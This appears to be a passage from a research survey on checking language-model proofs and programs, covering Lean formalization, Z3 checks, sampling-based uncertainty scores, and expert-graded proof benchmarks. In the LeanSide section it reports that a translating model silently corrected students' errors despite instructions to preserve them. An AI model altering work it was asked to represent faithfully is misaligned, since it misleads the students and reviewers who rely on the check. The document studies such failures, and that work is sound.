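The size of the gain also depends on the baseline FaithSieve is compared with. With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as the direct judge. The direct judge was told to give only a verdict, and on the university proofs it could write at most 64 tokens, so it had almost no room to work through the mathematics in writing. A vote over five direct judgements, which used only about 4,600 tokens, reached 76.0% on those proofs, 8.5 points below FaithSieve. Two critics with an adjudicator reached the same score.

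Wang and colleagues ran controls with similar budgets, but only with Qwen3.5-9B and on 200 BIG-Bench Mistake problems, which involve arithmetic, tracking swapped objects and matching brackets.

| Method | Exactly right | Tokens compared with FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | 61.0% | 100% |
| Vote among 241 direct judgements | 51.0% | 100% |
| Panel of separate reviewers | 52.0% | 124% |
| Decomposition with challenges and defences in plain language | 55.5% | 83% |

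Voting couldn't help much, because the model gave the same answer all 241 times on 90 of the 200 problems. The controls make it less likely that FaithSieve's advantage comes only from extra computation, but they don't show whether GPT-5.4 would match FaithSieve on actual proofs if it had a comparable budget for informal reasoning.

### Training a checker on labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label training data for a model that reads ordinary mathematical prose, so new proofs do not have to be translated into Lean.

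A Claude model wrote proofs in which each sentence came with the Lean step that carries it out. The model got no feedback from Lean, so it couldn't repair its mistakes. If the Lean proof compiled and matched the prose, every sentence counted as correct. Otherwise, the sentences before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing sentence and everything after it counted as incorrect. A second model tried to fix pure syntax errors and classified the remaining failures. The final collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

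Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels. For comparison, they trained the same model for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a large set of steps labelled by people. The benchmarks use different measures, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
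| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same procedure as the training data, so the other four rows are better evidence. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the checker picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, a modest gain over the 32.4% for a random choice. PRM800K also contains short solutions instead of proofs. Training on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model would show how much of the advantage comes from Lean, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

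An audit of the labels shows why a Lean failure is weak evidence of a mathematical error. Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 that Lean had accepted, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, it examined the flagged steps by type of failure.

| Reason recorded for the failure | Flagged steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| A rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
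| A theorem misapplied in Lean | 26 of 30 |
| Automation that couldn't finish the job | 23 of 30 |
| An unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| An invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the proofs whose first failure was on the formal side, including the first three types in the table. They kept proofs of the other two types, although the judge rated 43% of those flagged steps as sound. The judge may have missed some errors, but the remaining labels are probably noisy. Training can work despite such noise because it draws on thousands of examples, but someone checking their own proof needs a more reliable verdict.

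### Silent corrections in students' proofs

Student proofs are harder to translate than proofs by language models because students leave more unstated. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates a student's proof into Lean one claim at a time, tries to prove each claim, and translates the Lean version back into English. Study sessions with 23 participants from a linear algebra course produced 137 proofs, and experts reviewed every step.

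| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |

Translation was thus least reliable for the steps that most needed checking. The most common cause was that the model silently corrected the student's mistakes, although it had instructions to preserve them. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't compile such a product, so the model kept revising the statement in response to the compiler's messages until the mistake was gone.

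The students could see the English version of each Lean statement, so they sometimes noticed the difference and found their own mistake. Their judgement matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. In three cases they missed the change, usually because the step had a green mark and they went straight to the steps with error messages.

LeanSide also marked 4% of the faithfully translated correct steps as wrong, so it reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. Some steps used an unusual strategy for which its small library had no lemmas. Others didn't state the size of a matrix, so the translation treated the matrix as an ordinary number. Guo and colleagues chose fast, inexpensive models for the classroom, and expect stronger ones to reduce these errors.

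Verifying a step did not always confirm the student's reasoning. In one student's proof, both sides of an equation reduced to 0, so the step was true for a reason the student hadn't intended. In another proof, the prover used the final conclusion to prove an earlier step, which is circular reasoning that a list of permitted premises should prevent.

### When the reference proof fails the check

Researchers often judge models against human reasoning. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) tested whether human reasoning is a suitable standard. They used P-FOLIO, which adds human-written derivations to the FOLIO logic problems. Each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. A language model translated the steps into first-order logic, and Z3, an automated solver, checked whether each step followed from those it cited.

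Of 1,305 steps that Z3 could check, 230 didn't follow. Ansari and Liza then gave Z3 all the problem's original premises and examined the steps that still failed.

| Explanation | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step follows from the full set of premises | 191 |
| The person reasoned incorrectly | 21 |
| The model mistranslated the step | 11 |
| The dataset's formal version of a premise was wrong | 7 |

Most failures therefore came from incomplete citations. For example, one derivation concluded that some German politician belonged to two parliaments, but cited only the premise about a man's membership, not the separate premise that he was a German politician.

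An annotator made a reasoning error about a song by Harry Styles. The premise was that the song doesn't meet all three of these conditions: it is classical, Max listens to it, and it is from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song isn't from the 12th century, which doesn't follow, because the premise is also true if the song isn't classical or Max doesn't listen to it.

A mistranslation can also let a step pass. In a sample of 50 steps that passed, Ansari and Liza found four unfaithful translations. They had already excluded 354 problems whose formal premises didn't support the dataset's answers, so the remaining 386 derivations are probably cleaner than the dataset as a whole.

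Recording premises, as PARC does, makes missing ones visible. A checker that always supplies the full set of premises will accept steps whose stated justification is inadequate, but never supplying it means rejecting many conclusions that are true and easy to support. If the checker reported results for both the stated premises and the full set, the author could see whether to add a citation or rethink the step.

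### What a failed proof attempt shows

Z3's failures are more informative than a timeout in Lean. Z3 reached a definite answer on every query in that study, so each failure means that the premises, as translated, can be true while the conclusion is false. When Lean runs out of time, we learn only that this prover didn't find a proof within the limit. The statement may be false, or true but hard to prove, or easy to prove with a lemma that the prover didn't find. We learn even less from code that doesn't compile, since Lean never had a complete statement to check.

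A formal refutation is much stronger, but it requires care in a proof by contradiction. Contradictory assumptions imply every statement, so in the √2 proof Lean could prove the negation of a sound step such as "a is even". A system that counts any proof of the negation as a refutation would reject the step. A safer test requires a case in which all the premises the step relies on are true and its conclusion is false.

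Contradictory assumptions can also come from a bad translation. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, test for them by asking the prover to derive "False" from the translated explanation. If the prover succeeds, the translated statements contradict each other, and the model revises the translation. This test suits their everyday explanations, such as why people on a park bench are outdoors. But a proof by contradiction derives "False" on purpose, so a checker has to know which assumptions the author intends to refute.

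In their results, too, some failures came from missing premises. The prover couldn't infer "outside" from "at the park", for instance, because no premise connected the two. With GPT-4o, only 39 of 100 explanations of everyday scenes passed at first, but 89 passed after the model repaired them using the prover's feedback. Such repairs improve an explanation, but in an evaluation they would hide what the original left out.

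### Mathematics that is hard to formalize

Much of the evidence comes from areas that suit Lean. The olympiad set in FaithSieve covers only algebra and number theory, where a step is often one equation or implication. Wang and colleagues list geometry and combinatorics among the areas that remain difficult. A geometric argument may rely on a diagram to show which side of a line a point is on, and the formal version must state this as an assumption. In combinatorics, the translator must choose how to represent the arrangements being counted, and a slightly different choice can change the answer.

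FaithSieve's university results were also uneven. It gave exactly the right answer for all 40 linear algebra proofs but only 18 of 30 in convex analysis. Direct judging was also weakest in convex analysis, so formalization may not be the main cause of the low score.

Advanced mathematics also uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Of these, 38 required new definitions, an average of 2.4 per problem, for concepts such as Gorenstein rings. The models tested in 2025 solved none of the 100 in Lean, but that result is now badly out of date. Stronger provers still have to prove the basic theorems about a new concept before they can check a step that a specialist would consider routine. Someone also has to confirm that each new definition matches the intended concept, because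 a mistake in it changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

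## Checking answers and program behaviour across samples

When it isn't practical to translate a proof or a program into a formal language, a checker can still compare several samples, but comparing them sentence by sentence doesn't work well. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every integer n. One sample handles odd and even n separately. Another factors the expression as n(n + 1) and uses the fact that one of two consecutive integers is always even. Both proofs are correct but have almost no sentence in common, so a check that looks for each sentence in the other samples would wrongly flag correct sentences.

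Samples can also agree on a mistake. A car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, because it covers 120 km in three hours. If every sample instead takes the mean of the two speeds, they all agree on 45 km/h.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement measures how stable a model's output is. It is evidence of correctness only if right answers recur more often than wrong ones. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability $p$ and the various wrong answers with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$. If two independent samples agree, the probability that their shared answer is right is

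$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

| Chance that one sample is right | Wrong answers | Chance that two matching samples are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ten, equally likely | 91% |
| 50% | Only one | 50% |
| 30% | Fourteen, equally likely | 72% |
| 30% | Only one | 16% |

In the last row, agreement lowers the chance that an answer is right to below the 30% for a single sample. Agreement raises that chance exactly when the right answer is more common than the average wrong answer, with each wrong answer weighted by how often it comes up. The calculation also assumes that the problem has one right answer and that the checker can tell when two answers are equal.

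### Final answers

The simplest replacement for comparing sentences is to compare final answers. The self-consistency method samples several solutions and picks the most common answer. Equal answers can look different, as 1/√2 and √2/2 do, so the comparison needs an algebra program to test whether their difference simplifies to zero.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-consistency with two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points over a single solution. On ProofWriter, the set of simple deduction problems, it added 2.4 points for GPT-5.4-nano and nothing for Gemini. Every ProofWriter problem in this test had the answer "proved" or "disproved", so all the wrong samples for a problem had to agree, which may partly explain why voting helped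 so little.

Comparing answers doesn't help with a task such as "prove that n² + n is even", which has no final answer to compare. It also can't reveal a wrong argument that reaches the right answer. Knowing the correct answer doesn't seem to help much with finding such arguments. Ling and colleagues had four models look for wrong steps in solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

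### Regenerating one step

A checker can also compare results one step at a time. It gives a model the premises of a step without the result, has the model work out the result several times, and compares its answers with the original result. Farquhar and colleagues similarly turned claims about people into questions.

The earlier solution multiplied 12 boxes by 8 pens and got 86. If the checker samples answers to "How many pens are in 12 boxes of 8?", most should be 96, which would expose the error. The next step, 86 × 2 = 172, would rightly pass, since only its premise is wrong.

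The method depends on good premise links. If the checker supplies the whole solution instead of just the linked premises, the model may copy the missing result from a later line. The checker must also ask the right question. To catch the glasses error that FacTool missed, it would have to ask what the glasses cost instead of repeating the multiplication. Some steps, such as "it suffices to show that n is even", have no result to compare.

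### Reasoning and answers together

Sampled outputs can reach the same answer through different reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs gave New York as the answer, but each based it on a different company. The paper's method, RACE, therefore scores the reasoning as well as the answer.

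RACE takes one main output and five samples. A fine-tuned language model first condenses each chain of reasoning to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores, where a higher total means a greater risk of error:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | How strongly the sampled reasoning contradicts each main step |
| Answer uncertainty | Entropy over groups of similar answers |
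| Alignment | How poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers |
| Internal coherence | The share of names and other entities that the condensed reasoning leaves out |

The first score works like SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant, with condensed steps in place of sentences, but RACE gives more weight to steps that matter more to the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions. The AUROC values here are for seven models that write out their reasoning, tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

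| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning compared by an entailment model | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant, applied to answers | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Entropy over groups of answers | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| RACE | 0.77 to 0.81 |

On the five models where Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, the reasoning score alone reached 0.75 to 0.80 when the reasoning was condensed, but only 0.58 to 0.66 when the full text was used, cut at blank lines. The full text contains abandoned ideas and repetition, which differ between samples even when the main argument is the same.

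These results may not carry over to mathematics, because none of the four sets contains mathematical problems. The same kind of entailment model did poorly on proofs and arithmetic, and condensing a proof could remove the step that is wrong. The labels record only whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment shows that inconsistent reasoning helps predict wrong answers but does not show whether RACE can find invalid steps.

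### Merging several solutions into one graph

Ling and colleagues used several solutions to write a new one. Their system, CRAFT, samples five solutions and removes steps that share unusually few words with the rest. A language model then turns each solution into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical relations as arrows. Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1, based 70% on the language model's confidence and 30% on the overlap in wording between the two steps.

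CRAFT merges the five graphs and averages each arrow's weight, counting it as 0 in any solution that lacks the arrow. It deletes arrows with an average below 0.3, then breaks any cycle by removing its weakest arrow. Finally, a language model follows the graph and writes a new solution one step at a time.

An arrow that appears in only one of five solutions can average at most 1/5 = 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it. If four samples proved that n² + n is even by cases and one factored it as n(n + 1), the shorter proof would probably disappear. That does no harm here, but the same rule would remove the only correct argument if the other four samples made the same mistake. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify errors on hard problems.

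CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight model-dataset combinations, but most of its gain in mathematics didn't require several solutions.

| | One solution | Vote on answers | CRAFT with one solution | CRAFT with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 33.7% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 44.1% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Gemini, Omni-MATH | 45.1% | 55.1% | 61.8% | 62.6% |
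| Gemini, OlympiadBench | 61.6% | 63.8% | 73.8% | 75.6% |

The last two columns come from a separate run, in which the full system's scores differ from the main results by up to 3.3 points. CRAFT scored 12 to 17 points above the ordinary single solution even when it had only one solution to work from, and so no consensus to find. Four more solutions added 0.8 to 6.1 points, so most of the improvement probably comes from rewriting the solution step by step and, for Gemini, from an extra pass designed for mathematics.

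### Running programs on shared inputs

Programs are easier to compare than proofs because a checker can run them. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) describe a checker that samples several programs for a task and runs them all on the same list of inputs. A program's execution signature is the list of its outputs, with any crash recorded by its error type. Programs with identical signatures go into the same group.

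Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list. Ten samples might show three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Samples | [1, 2, 3] | [4, 1, 9, 7] | [5, 5, 3] | [6, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sort, then take the second from the end | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B. Remove duplicates, then do the same | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| C. Sort, then take the second from the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

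The checker can now calculate semantic entropy as before, except that it groups samples by their execution results instead of using an entailment model or, as in functional entropy, a language model. For groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90.

Because only the group sizes count, the entropy would still be 0.90 if A, B and C disagreed on every input, although that would be a much more serious disagreement. He and colleagues therefore measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between groups $i$ and $j$, which is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. Here A and B differ on one input out of four, so their distance is 0.25. The distance is 0.5 between A and C and 0.75 between B and C. (If one or both programs crash on an input, that input adds between 0.6 and 1 to the count of differences.)

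With $p_i$ for the share of samples in group $i$ and $c^*$ for the group of the program that the user will see, the two scores are

$$\text{SDE}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij},\qquad \text{DSDE}=\sum_{i\neq c^*}p_i\,d_{c^*i}.$$

SDE measures how varied the samples are overall and equals about 0.10 in this example. DSDE measures how strongly the other samples disagree with the displayed program. It is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.125 if that program is an A, but 0.525 if it is a C.

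He and colleagues tested these scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, using ten programs and ten inputs per problem. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the first program was correct.

| Model | Problems solved | DSDE | DiffTrust | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
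| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

DiffTrust also runs the programs but treats disagreement as all or nothing. HonestCoder compares the programs' text and structure, and the semantic entropy baseline uses a language model to group them. None of these baselines computes ordinary entropy over the same execution groups, so the comparison can't show how much of the result comes from measuring distance and how much from running the programs. In the first two rows, HonestCoder's AUROC and two further correlations match to three decimals. This is very unlikely for two models with such different success rates, so one row may contain a copying error.

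### Symbolic execution instead of chosen inputs

Symbolic execution can cover many inputs at once, so in principle it removes the need to choose test inputs. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sampled five programs per problem and used a symbolic execution tool, CrossHair, to look for an input on which two programs differ. They grouped the programs by the results and calculated an uncertainty score from the groups.

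On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the uncertainty score's correlation with the share of tests passed was between −0.51 and −0.56 for a version of GPT-3.5, depending on how the samples were weighted. A negative correlation is desirable because it means that higher uncertainty goes with fewer passed tests. The correlation was only −0.04 when an entailment model grouped the samples.

The main weakness is that two programs count as equivalent if CrossHair finds no difference between them within ten seconds. Complicated programs are the most likely to run out of time, so the method can report the most agreement for the programs it has checked least thoroughly. Wrongly matching one pair can also merge two whole groups, because the method treats programs as equivalent whenever a chain of equivalent pairs connects them.

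Sharma and David also tested a rule that withholds programs with high uncertainty, and reported that it wrongly accepted only 0.01% of them. This figure is almost certainly a mistake, because LiveCodeBench had 831 problems and a single wrong acceptance would be 0.12%. They may have meant a fraction of 0.01, which is 1% and would also make the reported outcomes add up to nearly 100%.

A later comparison was less favourable to symbolic execution. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of grouping programs. Grouping by execution had the strongest correlation with correctness on all four models, while grouping by symbolic execution generally had a much weaker one. Symbolic execution often ran out of time, and it explored invalid inputs, such as negative array lengths, unless someone specified which inputs were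 allowed.

### Samples from different models

Wei and colleagues also measured how often a model repeats the same mistake. They had two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, write six programs for each of a set of easy LiveCodeBench problems. Among the problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or all six were wrong in the same way on 31% for GLM and 49% for Qwen. Semantic entropy would be low in these cases, so the user would have no warning.

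With three programs from each model, this figure fell to 6%. Part of the drop occurs because one model may solve a problem that the other gets wrong, but two models can also fail in different ways. In one problem, a program had to go through a list backwards and count the steps needed to collect certain numbers. Qwen made the same counting error three times, while GLM made an error about the order of the list.

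Their score, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the models' probabilities for each kind of behaviour and then calculates the entropy. With $L$ models, it splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{ensemble}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}H_\ell+\text{JSD}.$$

The first part is the average entropy within each model. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the models disagree with each other. If one model always produces behaviour A and the other always produces B, each has an entropy of 0, but the ensemble has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If both always produce the same wrong behaviour, the ensemble's entropy is 0.

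In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues always used twelve programs, drawn from either one model or two. Pairing models from different families strengthened the correlation with correctness from −0.67 to −0.74 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.60 to −0.71 for gpt-oss-20B. Pairing two models from the same family helped less, and made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120B, possibly because related models make more of the same mistakes.

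The next table shows how many correct programs a checker could accept if it may also accept 5% of the wrong ones.

| Main model | Entailment groups | Execution groups, one model | Execution groups, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5% | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 6% | 41% | 60% |

A checker that accepted programs at random would also accept 5% of the correct ones, so the entailment groups were practically useless. The last two columns are harder to compare, because the second model changes the pool of candidate programs as well as the score. A test of the score alone would apply the one-model and two-model scores to the same programs.

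### How the choice of inputs limits the check

In the second-largest example, all three behaviours return 2 for [1, 2, 3]. If that were the only input, the ten programs would form one group with an entropy of 0. Only the list [5, 5, 3] separates A from B. But the task does not specify whether duplicates count, so this disagreement reveals an ambiguity in the task rather than a clear error.

On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, He and colleagues found no measurable trend when they increased the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000. The source of the inputs mattered more. By default, their program made small changes to the benchmark's own test inputs, which gave the check an advantage because its inputs resembled the tests later used to judge correctness. When the program instead created inputs from the function's interface and the problem's wording, DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79.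 The largest drop for either score, on a set of C++ problems, was 0.09.

Language models can write the inputs too, but the inputs may then reflect the same mistaken assumptions as the programs. If a model assumes that lists never contain duplicates, it may write a program that mishandles duplicates and a set of inputs that contains none. Adding expected outputs makes this worse, because a model that misunderstood the task can write a test that incorrect programs pass. Wei and colleagues warn that generated tests may not capture the specification, and they used generated inputs only to compare programs. However, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote both the inputs and some of the programs, and Wei and colleagues did not measure whether this hid any errors.

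Checking for identical outputs is also the wrong test when a task has several correct outputs. In BigCodeBench, where tasks use many software libraries and some involve randomness, two valid programs can return different results. He and colleagues therefore grouped programs by whether their outputs met the conditions in the specification. The AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.67, well below its score on LiveCodeBench.

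### Using uncertainty to trigger another attempt

These scores can be used to make a model try again when its uncertainty is high. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*. To avoid the extra computation of sampling, they trained a classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. If the predicted uncertainty was high, the model rewrote the program, up to a limit of five attempts. They compared this with having the model try again until its program passed the tests.

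| Model | Benchmark | First attempt correct | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

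Retrying when uncertain made the results worse in five of the six cases. Even if an uncertainty score ranks programs fairly well, replacing an uncertain program helps only if the new one is more likely to be correct. The first attempt used the model's most probable tokens, while later attempts involved randomness, so retrying sometimes replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

The losses on HumanEval are small. The test used only 31 problems, so a drop of 3 percentage points is one problem, and the largest drop is three problems. The second policy also had an unfair advantage, because it had access to the tests that decided the score. The comparison shows how valuable good tests are, but it doesn't show that uncertainty scores are useless when tests are missing. Larger models and better scores might give different results.

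### Comparing code with its documentation and specification

A checker can compare a single program with other descriptions of what it should do, instead of sampling many programs. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares the code, a docstring (a description in ordinary English) and formal annotations, which are preconditions and postconditions like those in a Hoare triple. It runs six checks and accepts the program only if all six succeed.

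| Start from | Produce or check | How Clover compares |
|---|---|---|
| Code | That it satisfies the annotations | A formal proof |
| Annotations | New code | Outputs on a set of inputs |
| Docstring | New code | Outputs on a set of inputs |
| Docstring | New annotations | A formal proof of equivalence |
| Code | New docstring | A language model's judgement |
| Annotations | New docstring | A language model's judgement |

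The first check alone would accept annotations that are true but too weak. For example, if a function returns the largest number m in a list, the annotation "m is at least as large as every element" is true, but it would also be true of a function that always returns a number larger than every element. In the second check, a language model rebuilds the code from the annotations, with the function renamed "foo" so that the model can't infer the function's purpose from its name. If the annotations don't require m to be in the list, the rebuilt code may behave differently from the original and reveal the omission, unless the model guesses the purpose correctly anyway.

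With GPT-4 as the language model, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct programs in a collection of textbook exercises and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection. A program must pass all six of Clover's checks, which helps to explain why it rejected some correct programs. If the checks were independent and equally reliable, each would need to pass about 98% of correct programs for 87% to pass all six.

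Agreement among the three descriptions doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted. If one model misunderstands the request and then writes all three, they can still agree. The check is stronger if a person writes or reviews at least one of them. The exercises were also simple enough that a few test inputs could usually reveal a difference, which is less likely for large programs.

### Breaking "the bug is fixed" into claims about behaviour

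Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation for coding agents, because a single run may involve dozens of actions. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance of success from one run. It uses a language model to break the claim that the agent accomplished its task into smaller claims that are together equivalent to it.

If an agent had to fix a loop that skipped the last item in a list, the first two claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the change caused no new defects. The first then becomes "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once", which is specific enough to check. These claims describe what the software has to do for the agent's report to be true, whereas atomic claims from a biography come from splitting the text itself.

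The language model then attaches evidence from the log. An action in which the agent ran the repaired function and got the expected output would support the claim about the loop. If the agent also gave up on running the project's test suite, the graph marks the claim as unverified at that point. The model estimates a probability $c_G$ for each of the most specific claims, $\mathcal{L}$, and multiplies them:

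$$\text{confidence}=\prod_{G\in\mathcal{L}}c_G.$$

King and colleagues compared this with asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, directly for its confidence. They measured AUROC and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, graph | AUROC, direct | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
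| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office software) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The graphs made the confidence much more realistic but no better at separating successful runs from failed ones, and on software repairs they made it worse at this. Multiplication probably explains part of this pattern, because it lowers confidence in every run with several claims. Five claims at 0.93 each give 0.70, for example, which is close to the 73% success rate on SWE-Bench Verified. Multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because King and colleagues report that the graphs kept an advantage after they rescaled the scores to correct for overconfidence.

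Qwen also judged each run ten times, and the share of favourable verdicts was used as its confidence. The calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.45, far above the graphs' error on every benchmark. A judge can therefore repeat the same wrong verdict, just as a programmer model can repeat the same bug.

The graph can help a person find the weak point in a report, since a low score can be traced to a specific claim and its evidence. But it covers only the requirements the language model identified. In the earlier case of the agent that had to preserve database indexes, the faulty repair could have received a high score if the graph had no claim about tables that already had a key.

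## Judging whole proofs against human grades

All the methods so far either divide an output into parts or compare several outputs. A simpler approach is to give a capable model the entire proof and ask whether it is correct.

There is a strong case for judging a proof as a whole. Anyone who reads the √2 proof from beginning to end can see that the first sentence is a supposition and that a and b keep their meaning throughout. A tool that cuts the proof into pieces loses this context and has to rebuild it with lists of premises, which take work to produce and may be incomplete. Some errors, such as a missing case, don't belong to any one piece. On this view, splitting proofs made up for the weakness of earlier models, and a model that can follow a whole proof doesn't need to split it.

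### Prompts, rubrics and votes

In the simplest setup, the judge sees the problem and the proof and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges give a grade from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and may also see a reference solution and a marking scheme. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gave one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later stages. A proof with a flawed lemma could get at most 5 points.

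Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help a model grade proofs that experts had already graded. OpenAI's o3 missed the expert grade by an average of 1.68 points with neither document, 1.33 with the reference solution, 1.07 with the marking scheme, and 0.96 with both. Most of the gain came from the marking scheme, which lists the parts that a proof of that problem needs. A judge using this list reads the whole proof but still grades it in smaller units.

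Several later studies use IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded solutions that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released with *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Plain agreement with the experts can be misleading on such a set. In a sample of 200 solutions, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time, as Grayzel (2026) points out in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, so failing everything scores 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way:

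$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the experts each pass proofs. Failing everything gives a kappa of 0. For grades from 0 to 7, researchers often use a weighted version in which an error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one.

Verdicts from several judges can also be combined by vote. Grayzel had three inexpensive models grade all 1,000 solutions with access to a reference solution, and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass.

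| Rule for accepting a proof | Accepted proofs that experts passed | Expert-passed proofs that the rule accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 74% | 91% |
| All three judges pass it | 86% | 78% |

Overall agreement with the experts was nearly the same under both rules (86% and 88%), so the choice of rule mainly affects which kind of mistake is more common. Even under the stricter rule, experts had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

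### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people, all of whom had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it, graded the proofs over four weeks. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave a reason, but could abstain or mark a judgement as uncertain. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible flaws written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without its verdict. The model's agreement with the graders did not change significantly after they began seeing the list.

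A proof counted as correct if it deserved at least 5 of 7 points. A proof loses only one point for missing an easily settled edge case, so the proof that x² ≥ 0 could pass without covering x = 0. The label therefore records whether a proof is nearly complete, which is a weaker standard than requiring every step to be valid.

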